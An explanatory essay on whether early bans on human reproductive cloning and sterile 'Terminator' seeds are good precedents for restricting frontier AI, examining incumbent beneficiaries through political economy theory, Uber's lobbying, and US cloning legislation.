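# Existing beneficiaries and early bans on technology, from cloning and sterile seeds to frontier AI

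## The argument and its terms

Governments usually regulate a technology after people have begun to use it, but occasionally they act first. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that governments then rushed to ban human cloning, which nobody had ever tried. Similarly, sterile seeds came under an international moratorium before any farmer had planted them. Plant scientists engineer these seeds so that the harvested grain will not germinate, which stops farmers from saving part of the crop to sow the next year. The technique is formally called variety-level genetic use restriction technology, or V-GURT, and campaigners called it "Terminator".

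Neither technology has come into use since. Scientists quoted in Vilnius University's *Biotechnologist Dr Barasa* know of no living person medically confirmed to be a clone, and hardly anyone believes the religious group that announced 14 cloned children in the early 2000s. On sterile seeds, ISAAA's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies Reviewed* (2007) cites a scientific review that found no commercial use or field tests, and Lombardo's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies* (2019) describes a de facto global moratorium that is far from ending.

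Governments banned cloned children and sterile seeds early, but they did not do the same with AI chatbots. The rollout of generative AI outpaced policy, and many of its risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). A common explanation for the difference is that almost nobody had anything to lose from the earlier bans. If that is right, those bans were easy cases and don't prove that the world can say no to advanced AI.

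### Who gains and who loses

An *anticipatory restriction* is a ban, moratorium or binding limit that a government or international body adopts before a technology is in ordinary use. An *incumbent beneficiary* is a firm, user or researcher who already gains from a technology and would lose something under a restriction.

Animal cloning has all of these. Greely mentions companies that clone dogs and livestock for paying customers, a champion polo team that had ridden cloned ponies for several years, and Shoukhrat Mitalipov, a biologist in Oregon who began work on cloning shortly after Dolly. If all animal cloning were banned, the companies would lose their income and what they have invested in laboratories. The polo team would lose a practice it is used to. Mitalipov would lose a good part of his career's work. His group used more than 15,000 monkey eggs, obtained stem cells from cloned monkey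 embryos in 2007, and needed six more years to obtain them from cloned human embryos.

A ban on *reproductive cloning*, which means creating a cloned embryo to produce a baby, would take nothing from any of them. Mitalipov's human work is *research cloning* (also called therapeutic cloning), which means creating a cloned human embryo for laboratory study or to obtain stem cells, and he did not try to start a pregnancy. So whether a technology has incumbents depends partly on how the lawmaker defines it.

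A *prospective beneficiary* expects to gain from a technology that is not yet in use. Greely's example is a couple who have lost a child and would like to clone it. A seed company that has paid for research on sterile seeds and hopes to sell fresh seed every season is also a prospective beneficiary. The boundary with incumbents is blurry here, because the company has invested in the technology before selling any sterile seeds.

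A *defender of existing practice* is someone who gains from a ban because the new technology would damage their way of life or livelihood. Farmers who save their own seed are the clearest example. Lombardo notes that opponents saw sterile seeds as a way of tying farmers to the seed monopolies of multinational companies. Whole countries can also be defenders of existing practice. Tsioumani and Rabitz (2025), in *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity*, explain that in the 1990s most developing countries had little or no biotechnology of their own and opposed a field that seemed likely to benefit big agricultural exporters and put importers at risk. The European Union wanted strict international rules partly because its industry trailed those of the United States and Canada. Few people stood to lose from a ban on sterile seeds, while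 many expected the seeds themselves to harm them.

A *constituency* consists of beneficiaries who know their stake and act on it politically, by lobbying, voting, protesting or disobeying. Many beneficiaries never become one, and some change sides. The forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?* looks at the bans on child labour, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, and concludes that businesses oppose a ban while it threatens their profits and support it once they have a substitute that their rivals lack. The author read one article per case, so this is a hypothesis more than a finding, but it is enough to show that one can't infer a firm's lobbying position from its finances alone.

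Finally, a restriction *holds* when it stays in force and the restricted practice does not openly occur, whether or not the restriction is the reason. A ban can therefore hold for decades without preventing anything. President Clinton declared a moratorium on human cloning soon after the Dolly announcement, but a commentator in MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly,…* remarked that it "stops nothing", because as far as anyone knew no such research was going on.

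### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that early and late restrictions differ in kind goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, and his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As the philosopher Marvin Croy reconstructs the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and can still change it. Collingridge thought these conditions seldom coincide, because "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

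Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but the car had become very hard to change. He called the early difficulty the prediction horn of the dilemma and the later one the control horn.

Collingridge thought technologies were hard to change late mainly because of *entrenchment*, in which other technologies adjust to the new one, so that changing it means changing them too. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also blamed competition, which narrows the options that firms and states consider, and the dogmatism of experts with a stake in the established technology. Parson gives a later, more directly political account in *Social Control of Technological Risks*,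 a law review article, writing that late control runs into "constituencies that have accreted around the technology". The argument about existing beneficiaries concerns only this political difficulty and leaves the engineering one aside. Either can occur without the other. A technology with no lobby may be ruinously expensive to replace, and firms may fight for years to keep a chemical that has a cheap substitute.

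According to the prediction horn of Collingridge's dilemma, too little is known about a new technology at the start to justify controlling it. But the recommendation on sterile seeds, quoted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, cites "the current absence of reliable data" as its reason that member countries should approve neither field tests nor sales until scientists could supply the data. The members of this United Nations treaty based control on the same lack of knowledge that Collingridge saw as an obstacle to it. With cloning, much of the objection was to the cloned child itself and did not depend on forecasting side effects.

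Critics have also found the dilemma too stark. Croy points out that knowledge comes by degrees. Someone launching an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more of its consequences than a carmaker in 1908. Parson adds that a new machine often does harm in familiar ways, such as through combustion fumes, and that industrial countries have controlled many such risks rather well. Regulators there lagged behind the polluters and then caught up. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not regard it as hopeless. He wanted people to prefer decisions they could reverse quickly and cheaply.

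A rough asymmetry of timing survives the criticism. In the version given in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which fits the present question better than Collingridge's, preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread once the designs and skills exist and the benefits are clear. But this difference in timing does not establish who resists or how hard.

### The argument in four premises

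With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A restriction holds when its supporters outweigh those who would fight it.
2. People who already gain from a technology fight harder for it than people who might gain later.
3. The bans on reproductive cloning and sterile seeds held mainly because almost nobody already gained from either.
4. Frontier AI has many who already gain.

Conclusion: those bans are poor precedents for restricting frontier AI.

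Premise 1 is empty if one judges who "outweighed" whom by who won. It needs a measure of weight taken before the outcome, such as money, votes, organisation or readiness to break the law. The supporters' weight includes that of people defending existing practice.

Premise 2 claims that incumbents fight harder, and the basis for this is obvious. Parson describes the benefits of innovation as concrete, immediate and private, and its harms as diffuse and delayed. An incumbent already has the benefit. But an expected benefit can be worth more than an existing one. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a survey of campaigns against technologies, treats the heavy investment in AI companies as evidence of how much their backers think future systems will be worth. Those investors are largely prospective beneficiaries, and they are not weak.

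Premise 3, the central historical premise, contains two claims: that the bans held, and that they held because of a lack of incumbents. Most of the evidence for the first claim does not support the second. Greely observes that many countries never banned human cloning and that nobody seems to have tried it there either, which he calls "a real mystery". Neither the law nor weak opposition to it can fully explain the absence of cloned babies in countries that would allow them. Perhaps there was little demand. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?*, says that nobody has really suggested a good reason to clone a person. Dushyanthen, in *30 years since Dolly the sheep*, gives safety as the main obstacle, because cloned animal embryos still fail at high rates and the risks to surrogate mothers and children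 would be unacceptable.

Low demand is a serious rival explanation, though hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. A product that never reached the market has no sales figures to show that people would have bought it. In the discussion of Harrison's survey, a reader remarked that once protesters stop a technology, it starts to look as if it had been doomed anyway, and Harrison agreed.

Premise 4 depends on what a government would restrict. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the training of more capable ones. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligent machines, proposes a ban on advanced AI research that would leave today's chatbots running. Exempting existing uses or users from a new restriction is called *grandfathering*. Under such a ban, ordinary users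 would keep what they have and lose only the next model, so they are prospective beneficiaries of what is restricted. The companies that train the models, and the researchers they employ, would still lose something now. So frontier AI certainly has incumbents, but counting chatbot users overstates how many of them a given rule would affect.

The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to incumbents. Maas reports on Verfassungsblog that some people doubt restraint is viable because the strategic stakes of advanced AI are so high. Rivalry between states would weigh against a ban even if no company yet made money from the technology.

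### Three readings of premise 3

"Held mainly because almost nobody already gained" can mean three different things, and they support very different conclusions about AI.

On the strictest reading, the absence of incumbents is a *necessary* condition, so no restriction holds where people already gain from the technology. Together with premise 4, this implies that a restriction on frontier AI will not hold, a much stronger claim than "poor precedent". A single restriction that held against established users or firms would refute the strict reading. Harrison's list includes possible counterexamples, such as Germany's exit from nuclear power, which went ahead although a 2010 extension of plant lifetimes had promised the energy companies around €73 billion in extra profit.

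Someone might mean instead that the absence of incumbents is *sufficient* for a ban to hold. A technology that nobody yet gained from but that still broke through its ban would refute this. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't tell us whether a restriction on AI would hold, because it covers only technologies without existing beneficiaries. It would, however, make the cloning and seed bans less useful as precedents. Those bans would have held regardless of their drafting, their enforcement or the moral feeling behind them, so we couldn't learn from them which of these things works when a ban has opponents.

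The modest reading is that a lack of incumbents merely *helps*:

P(a restriction holds, given no incumbents) > P(it holds, given incumbents), other things equal.

This claim is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to test, since a single counterexample does not refute it. It implies that a restriction on frontier AI is less likely to hold than the ban on reproductive cloning was. How much less likely depends on the size of the gap and on the factors covered by "other things equal": how much people want the technology, how many defenders of existing practice it threatens, and how easily inspectors can detect a violation. These factors also vary together. A technology that is dangerous or of little use will have few incumbents and few people willing to break a ban, so simply counting bans with and without incumbents would exaggerate the effect. The most informative cases are valuable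 technologies that nobody yet used and entrenched ones that governments restricted anyway.

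## Why people who already gain from a technology defend it harder

Premise 2 is that people who already gain from a technology fight harder for it than people who might gain later. Economists and political scientists have offered several possible reasons. The best known is the economist Mancur Olson's, though it is about the size of groups and has little to do with timing.

### Small groups with large stakes

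If a campaign defeats a harmful law, everyone the law would have hurt benefits, including those who did nothing. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, concluded that large groups therefore tend not to organise, even when every member would be better off if they did. He wrote that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or coercion or something else makes them act (quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom).

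Suppose a ban on a product would cost $1 billion in total, and a $10 million campaign would be sure to stop it. If five firms share the loss equally, each stands to lose $200 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If 100 million users share the loss equally, each stands to lose $10. No user will pay for the whole campaign, and one small donation makes no visible difference to its success, so most leave it to others. In general, a member who bears a share *s* of a group's loss *L* will pay the full cost *C* of a campaign when *sL* > *C*. Lecture notes from UC San Diego call a group with such a member "privileged" and give concentrated industries as the example. They add that small groups also cost less to organise.

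Large groups can overcome the free-rider problem by offering members something that non-members don't get, which Olson called a selective incentive. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993), a review of research on how policies shape politics, gives the example of the American Association of Retired People. The health insurance it sold gave older people a strong reason to join, and it grew into a lobby for the elderly with no equal in other countries.

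It seems to follow that the public will usually lose to industry. Melnick, a professor of American politics, describes this reasoning for air pollution, where each citizen gains a little from cleaner air while a fairly small number of companies pay for the rules.

Olson's reasoning doesn't require the gain to exist already. A firm that expects to earn $200 million from a future product has as much reason to lobby as one that would lose $200 million from a product it sells today, provided it is equally confident of the money. But the firm with a product on sale already has cash to spend on lobbying. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, a review written fifty years after Olson's book, discusses what economists call the by-product mechanism, in which a firm sells an ordinary product and spends some of the profit on a public good. Lobbying for a whole industry is such a good. A firm with nothing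 to sell yet has to pay its lobbyists with its investors' money, which is a handicap for a small start-up but hardly one for a company with very rich backers.

### Where a ban falls in Wilson's table

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, extended this line of thought from groups to laws. According to Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), Wilson sorted policy changes by whether their costs and their benefits are concentrated or dispersed, which gives four kinds of politics. Wilson used this method in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection he edited. The policy examples in the table are from Stanford GSB's teaching slides, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the last column applies the scheme to restrictions on technology.

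| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name | Policy example | Restriction on a technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | A cap on Uber's cars that taxi firms want |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | A ban on a polluting product that a few firms sell |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Rivers and harbours | A limit on the number of taxis, before Uber existed |
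| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | A ban on reproductive cloning |

The second row gets its name because the many who benefit are unorganised, so someone such as a politician or campaigner has to take up their cause.

As a technology spreads, the harm from banning it often becomes concentrated on a few companies. When cities limited the number of taxis, taxi owners gained a lot and each passenger paid a little more, so passengers had little reason to organise. Once Uber arrived, a limit on its cars would also have hurt one large company, which had every reason to fight. Similarly, a ban on reproductive cloning in 1997 did little harm to anyone. If clinics had been selling the procedure for ten years, the same ban would have put them out of business, and its politics would have been entrepreneurial, meaning that a few would bear the losses while many shared the benefits.

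Sterile seeds fit this pattern less well. A few seed companies had paid for the research, so the losses from a moratorium were already concentrated on them before any farmer sowed a seed. Banning a technology early therefore does not guarantee that the losses are spread widely. The table also leaves out how large the stakes are and how sure people are of them, which is largely what premise 2 is about.

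Concentrated interests do not always win. Pierson cites the business historian David Vogel on the wave of regulation that Congress passed in the early 1970s, which covered companies in many industries at once. Business organised in earnest afterwards, forming or reviving groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. The strength of the opposition on the day a restriction passes is therefore a poor guide to how strong it will become.

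### Voters who don't know whether they will win

Another explanation does not depend on lobbyists. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can vote against a change that would benefit a majority, even if everyone is rational, forward-looking and not averse to risk. Rodrik gives the clearest numerical example in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996), using an economic reform with payoffs in Polish zlotys. The same arithmetic applies directly to a new technology.

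Suppose that allowing the technology gives 51 out of 100 voters 5 each and costs the other 49 voters 1 each. The total gain is 51 × 5 − 49 × 1 = 206. Everybody knows these totals, but not everybody knows which group they will end up in. Forty-nine people can already tell that they will gain. The other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, so each of them expects

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76.

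All 51 vote to ban the technology, and the ban wins by 51 to 49. Now suppose the government had allowed the technology anyway. Two of the 51 discover that they gain from it and join the 49 who already knew they would, so a proposal to ban it loses by 51 to 49. Everyone's payoff is the same in both cases, and the two voters switch sides only because they have learned that they are winners.

The 1991 article has a similar example, in which a reform gives 60% of people 0.2 each and takes 0.2 from each of the other 40%. Two thirds of the winners know in advance who they are. The remaining 60% of the population expect to lose 0.067 each on average, so they vote no. The article addresses the historical puzzle of why business in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening the economy to trade, then became the policy's strongest defender after authoritarian governments imposed it.

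Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them will later oppose. In another of their examples, 30% of people gain 0.3 each and 70% lose 0.067 each, but only a third of the winners can identify themselves beforehand. The remaining 90% of the population expects a small average gain of 0.015, so the reform passes. Once people see how they have done, a majority wants to repeal it. Fernandez and Rodrik stress that wrongly rejecting a reform is the more lasting mistake, because trying a reform shows people who wins, while voters who reject it learn nothing and go on rejecting it. An anticipatory restriction can therefore survive one vote after another simply because nobody has found out whether they would like the technology.

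The model assumes that repeal takes everyone back to the old prices. That isn't possible once people have rebuilt their lives around a technology, as Collingridge pointed out about cars. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, added that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it. Those who move then vote to keep the reform, even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start. Similarly, some people benefit from a technology because they adapted to it.

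This is a good argument for premise 2, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that decisions follow the number of people on each side, regardless of how much each person cares. In the example with 100 voters, the 49 certain winners expect to gain 245 in total, while the 51 doubters expect to lose 39. If influence were proportional to stakes, as it might be with perfectly efficient lobbying, the ban would fail before adoption as well as after. Fernandez and Rodrik acknowledge that such a mechanism would push through every efficient reform. The second assumption is that most people would end up gaining from the technology. Few people would ever use reproductive cloning, so the ban on it needs a different explanation.

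Rodrik explains that the government could not win over the doubters by promising to compensate the losers, because they would not believe the promise. After the change, a majority of 51 would want to keep the reform with or without compensation, and that majority could stop the payments.

### The price of a mug

In these examples, a gain of 5 is worth the same to a voter who has it and a voter who expects it, but experiments give reason to doubt that people value gains this way. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to a random half of their subjects and then let owners sell to non-owners. Because the mugs were assigned at random, the people who valued them most should have been about equally common in both groups, so roughly half the mugs should have been sold. Far fewer were. In one experiment, the median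 owner wanted $5.75 for the mug, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25.

The experimenters also ran markets in tokens that subjects could exchange for a fixed amount of cash. The tokens traded about as often as theory predicts, so the subjects evidently understood how to trade and did not find it too much trouble. The experimenters concluded that owning a thing raises its value to the owner, which they called the endowment effect. The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

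If technologies are like mugs, banning one after people adopt it hurts them more than twice as much as banning it beforehand, and they will presumably fight the ban harder. But later experiments suggest the effect is less general. When the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained subjects in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared. Other researchers found that people who already had a mug would pay about as much for a second, identical one as owners demanded for theirs. Loss aversion is hard to square with this result because these buyers were not giving up a mug, so the cause may just be ownership.

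Even if the effect is robust, the token markets suggest that it applies to users more than to firms. A company holds its product to sell it, so the product is closer to a token than to a mug. Users might well be attached to a service, but attachment alone doesn't make them a political constituency, because someone who would demand $5.75 to give up a mug may still not spend an evening lobbying to keep it. The mug experiments are therefore rather weak support for premise 2, but the voting argument for that premise doesn't rely on loss aversion.

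### Arrangements that create their own defenders

The beneficiaries discussed so far existed from the start and only had to organise. Pierson studies *policy feedback*, in which a policy itself creates or strengthens the groups that later defend it. In *Policy Makes Politics*, Campbell traces the idea to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs. Pierson quotes Schattschneider's summary that "new policies create a new politics".

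Pierson describes how a policy that hands out benefits, which he calls "spoils", gives the recipients a reason to organise for more. After Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans became a self-conscious movement that demanded better terms. Policies can also give groups resources. In Sweden the state let trade unions run unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Union membership rose to high and stable levels in the countries that chose this design.

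People also make commitments that are hard to undo. American public pensions have been pay-as-you-go since 1939, with current workers paying for current pensioners. If President Reagan had moved the country to private pensions, one generation of workers would have had to pay twice, once for their parents' retirement and once for their own. Britain had no mature scheme of this kind for earnings-related pensions, and Margaret Thatcher's government could shift a good deal of retirement income to private provision. Both leaders wanted similar reforms, and much of the difference in outcome came from how many people had already planned their lives around the old system.

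Pierson was writing about government programmes, but his argument extends naturally to technology. He borrowed the idea of lock-in from economic historians who had studied technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed standard after people had invented more efficient layouts. Governments also decide whether to permit a product, and the users and suppliers it gains once permitted are much like the recipients of a new benefit.

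Two of Pierson's observations complicate premise 2. Lock-in tends to remove an issue from politics, because people stop proposing alternatives that have become unthinkable. An entrenched technology may therefore have strong defenders who never need to campaign, and a historian who counted protests and lobbying campaigns would underestimate their strength. Feedback can also create opponents. Middle-class reformers regarded Civil War pensions as a scandal of political patronage, and their reaction helped hold back federal social spending until the New Deal. Pierson calls the evidence on interest groups illustrative and says researchers don't know how common such effects are.

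### Growing too big to ban

Some firms set out to create this feedback. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title phrase for ventures that count on getting the law changed and plan for it from the start. Its main example is Uber, whose app connects passengers with private drivers.

A company using this method first enters a market without asking permission, usually arguing that the existing rules were written for something else. It then grows as fast as it can, at a loss if necessary. According to a 2016 draft of the article, Uber at times cut its prices so far that it was effectively paying customers to ride. If a regulator acts, the company calls on its users for support. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limits on Uber in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and directed them to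 a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

A company that mobilizes its users can overcome Olson's problem of large groups. Each Uber passenger had only a small stake, and ordinarily few would have written to the mayor. But the company had a large stake, could reach every user, and could let them protest with a few taps on a screen. It also provided selective incentives, offering free rides to people who would attend a protest at City Hall, and free T-shirts and sandwiches to passers-by who joined in. In a summary for Oxford's law faculty blog, Pollman and Barry warn that such companies will generally use this power for their own interests, not society's.

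However, popularity doesn't protect a technology from every branch of government, because judges don't need its users' votes the way a mayor does. Napster, a very popular service for sharing music files, went bankrupt after a court issued an injunction against it.

### Objections to premise 2

Users are numerous but diffuse, so by Olson's reasoning they may do nothing. Uber's success in New York shows that a company can get them to act, but it is only one city, chosen because the victory was spectacular. Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, tested the method more systematically by following Uber and Lyft across the American states from 2012 to 2019. They recorded where the companies had asked users to petition the state government and compared this with what the legislature did.

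States where the companies mobilised users were more than four times as likely to legalise ride-sharing. But their regulation was also over 75% more stringent, based on a count of four rules the companies opposed: higher insurance, fingerprint checks for drivers, commercial licences and yearly vehicle inspections. Ordinary lobbying was also associated with legalisation, but with looser rules. The difference may be that users wanted safety as well as rides. The additional strictness appeared only where users could edit the messages they sent to lawmakers, which suggests that some of them asked for things the companies had not intended.

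Companies do not choose at random where to mobilise users. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically by using protests by Airbnb hosts, but they make no causal claim. Their results still fit a modest version of premise 2, in which existing users can be enough to defeat an outright ban but are unreliable allies against regulation that lets the service continue. Uber seems to have noticed this, since it mobilised users less after 2015 and went on hiring lobbyists.

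American cities enacted 130 bans on ride-sharing between 2009 and 2019, many of them when plenty of residents were already using the apps. The companies asked state legislatures for laws that would override the local ones. In these cases, existing beneficiaries had more to do with whether a restriction lasted than with whether a government adopted it.

The other main objection is that incumbents often want regulation that hurts someone else more than it hurts them. American taxi companies, which already had to meet most of the safety rules that Uber opposed, campaigned to have them applied to Uber. For more than fifty years, car dealers have defended state laws that stop manufacturers from selling directly to the public. Some producers have accepted bans on their own products, and some AI companies have asked governments for limits on AI.

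Premise 2 needs to change, because incumbents defend a technology only as far as their income depends on it. A firm may oppose a ban on its current product but support one on the next generation, particularly if rivals are ahead in developing it. Exempting existing products from a ban, known as grandfathering, makes such support more likely because it lets the incumbent keep selling while keeping newcomers out.

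Incumbents can also lose to a newcomer. According to Pollman and Barry, Tesla was slowly winning most of its fights with the car dealers, although much larger manufacturers had tried for decades to weaken the same laws. Tesla was a young company whose plans depended on changing the law, and the dealers had been earning their living from it for half a century. Existing gains give people a motive and often the money to fight, but Tesla's record is evidence that people who only expect to gain can match them if they are determined enough.

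## Human cloning for reproduction and for research

Human cloning was politically two cases because different people wanted reproductive cloning and research cloning, even though scientists could use the same laboratory technique for both.

### One technique, two uses

Scientists call the technique somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or sperm. *Human Cloning*, a briefing for the US Congress (Johnson and Williams, 2006), explains that scientists remove an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. The egg then divides without sperm, and the embryo has the genes of whoever supplied the body cell. Dolly the sheep, cloned this way, was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

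A doctor could put a cloned human embryo into a woman's womb to produce a child. A researcher would instead grow the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys it. These cells can develop into almost any kind of tissue. Researchers hoped to clone an embryo from a diabetic patient, for example, and grow replacement cells that the patient's immune system would not reject.

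Cloning for reproduction and cloning for research use the same procedure for the first few days. A ban on the technique therefore also stops medical research, and allowing that research lets scientists practise much of what they would need to make a cloned baby.

For years neither procedure worked in people. Advanced Cell Technology, a company in Massachusetts, announced the first cloned human embryos in November 2001. It had put new nuclei into 19 eggs, seven of which began to divide but stopped at four to six cells. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo Suk's team in Seoul reported stem cells from cloned human embryos, but his university later found that the results were fabricated. Mitalipov's group in Oregon produced such cells in 2013, partly by adding caffeine to the liquid in which the embryos grew.

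### Who wanted a cloned child

Few people openly wanted to clone a child, and most of them worked outside mainstream science. Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced in January 1998 that he would open cloning clinics, but as far as Greely could tell, he took no steps to do so. Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic in Rome, and Panayiotis Zavos, of the University of Kentucky, offered cloning as a treatment for infertile couples. Both later claimed to have started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth, and Zavos disputed Antinori's claims.

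The Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth by genetic engineering, founded a cloning company called Clonaid in 1997. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, fifty women volunteered to carry cloned embryos for the movement. A wealthy American couple promised money in the hope of cloning their daughter, who had died in an accident at age ten. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, investigated Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia. The laboratory closed soon afterwards, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas.

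All of these people hoped to gain from cloning, but they had almost no political organisation, so they were not a constituency. The interests that visibly lobbied on the Senate's 1998 cloning bills were biotechnology companies, medical researchers, anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The Center itself campaigned for a moratorium on human cloning.

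In a CNN/Time poll after the news of Dolly, 89% of Americans agreed that cloning humans was "morally unacceptable". But cloning had a few well-known defenders. Karpf, a scholar of internet politics, recalls in a 2024 essay that Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in *Wired* that fear of clones was a form of racism.

### The bans on reproductive cloning

Some bans came before Dolly, including Germany's in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 and Iceland's in 1996, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of national laws as of 2004. Many more countries acted after 1997. The French government planned prison sentences of up to 20 years and a right for clones to take legal action against their makers, Deutsche Welle reported. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts about 46 countries with a ban, less than a quarter of the world's total.

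The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, adopted a protocol against human cloning in 1998. The protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and by 2017 only 23 of the Council's 47 members had done so (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*).

The United States passed no national ban. President Clinton's March 1997 order applied only to federal funding. The FDA claimed that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Some legal scholars doubted that the agency had this power, because its claim depended on treating a cloned embryo as a drug.

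### Who wanted research cloning

Research cloning had much better-connected supporters. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) represented nearly 850 companies. By 2002 about 70 associations, companies and universities had formed a coalition to defend research cloning, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). Columbia University, which had earned at least $270 million from its discoveries since 1982, had a representative on the coalition's board. The University of Wisconsin also had a seat, and it held a stem cell patent that would become more valuable if research cloning stayed legal.

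The coalition also included charities for people with Parkinson's disease and diabetes, which had spent years building networks of doctors, families and celebrities. Many legislators had a sick relative. Senator Zell Miller of Georgia said he supported research cloning because his son had diabetes and his late mother had had Alzheimer's disease. BIO's president, Carl Feldbaum, called the disease groups "by far the most powerful witnesses".

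Hardly any of these supporters were already benefiting from research cloning, because nobody had made it work. In late 2001, according to National Journal's *Lobbyists Line Up Over Cloning* (2001), Advanced Cell Technology was the only company that had announced plans to obtain stem cells from cloned embryos. Feldbaum thought a ban could disrupt the plans of about 45 member companies. According to *Losing goodwill* (2001), in the trade publication BioCentury, limits would affect only a handful of companies in the short term. Many of the chief executives who lobbied against a ban in 2002 ran companies whose share prices depended on investors' hopes rather than sales. The patients among the supporters were waiting for treatments that did not exist.

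The coalition included incumbents, but they were mostly protecting other work. Biotechnology companies copy genes and cells every day and call that cloning too. A BIO official said the organisation checked each bill to make sure it would not disrupt research. A loosely worded ban on human cloning could therefore draw opposition from companies that had no interest in human embryos.

This is evidence against the simple version of premise 2. Most of the people in the lobby had not yet benefited but expected to, and they fought hard. It probably mattered more that they already belonged to companies, universities and charities with money and access to politicians, whereas the people who wanted cloned children had no such organizations.

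### Why Congress passed nothing

Seed's announcement in January 1998 prompted US senators to introduce two rival bills in early February. Republicans led by Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and the majority leader, Trent Lott, wanted to ban the technique itself, whether used for reproduction or research, with prison terms of up to ten years. The Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy wanted to ban only the transfer of a cloned embryo into a woman's womb, and only for ten years.

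Lott tried to bring the Republican bill straight to the floor without committee hearings. Feinstein answered with a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end. The vote to end it failed, 42 to 54. Seachrist, reporting for the trade publication BioWorld, quotes Connie Mack, a Republican and cancer survivor who had lost both parents and a brother to the disease. Mack said his whole family opposed cloning, but 71 patient groups and scientific organisations and 27 Nobel laureates opposed the bill or worried about its effect on research, and he voted to block it.

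BIO spent more than $1.6 million between July 1997 and December 1998 on lobbying for all the industry's concerns, with human cloning among the main ones. BIO paid an outside firm another $40,000 to help defeat the cloning legislation. Richard Doerflinger, who lobbied for the Republican bill on behalf of the American Catholic bishops, said his side was heavily outspent. But this doesn't prove that money decided the vote. Endeavors describes research in which Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists studied a wide range of American policy disputes and found that the richer side won only half the time. The bill also had weaknesses. Doerflinger thought the vote ill-advised, another campaigner against cloning called the drafting poor, and abortion-rights groups worked against it.

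The Democratic bill would have banned only what nearly everyone opposed, yet it died in committee. Doerflinger believed its purpose was to help defeat the Republican bill. A former aide to Bond said the industry seemed ready to oppose anything. Feinstein's office said she had enough support and blamed the committee's leaders for never holding a vote. There was also little sense of urgency, since Kennedy had assured the Senate that "no reputable scientist wants to clone human beings".

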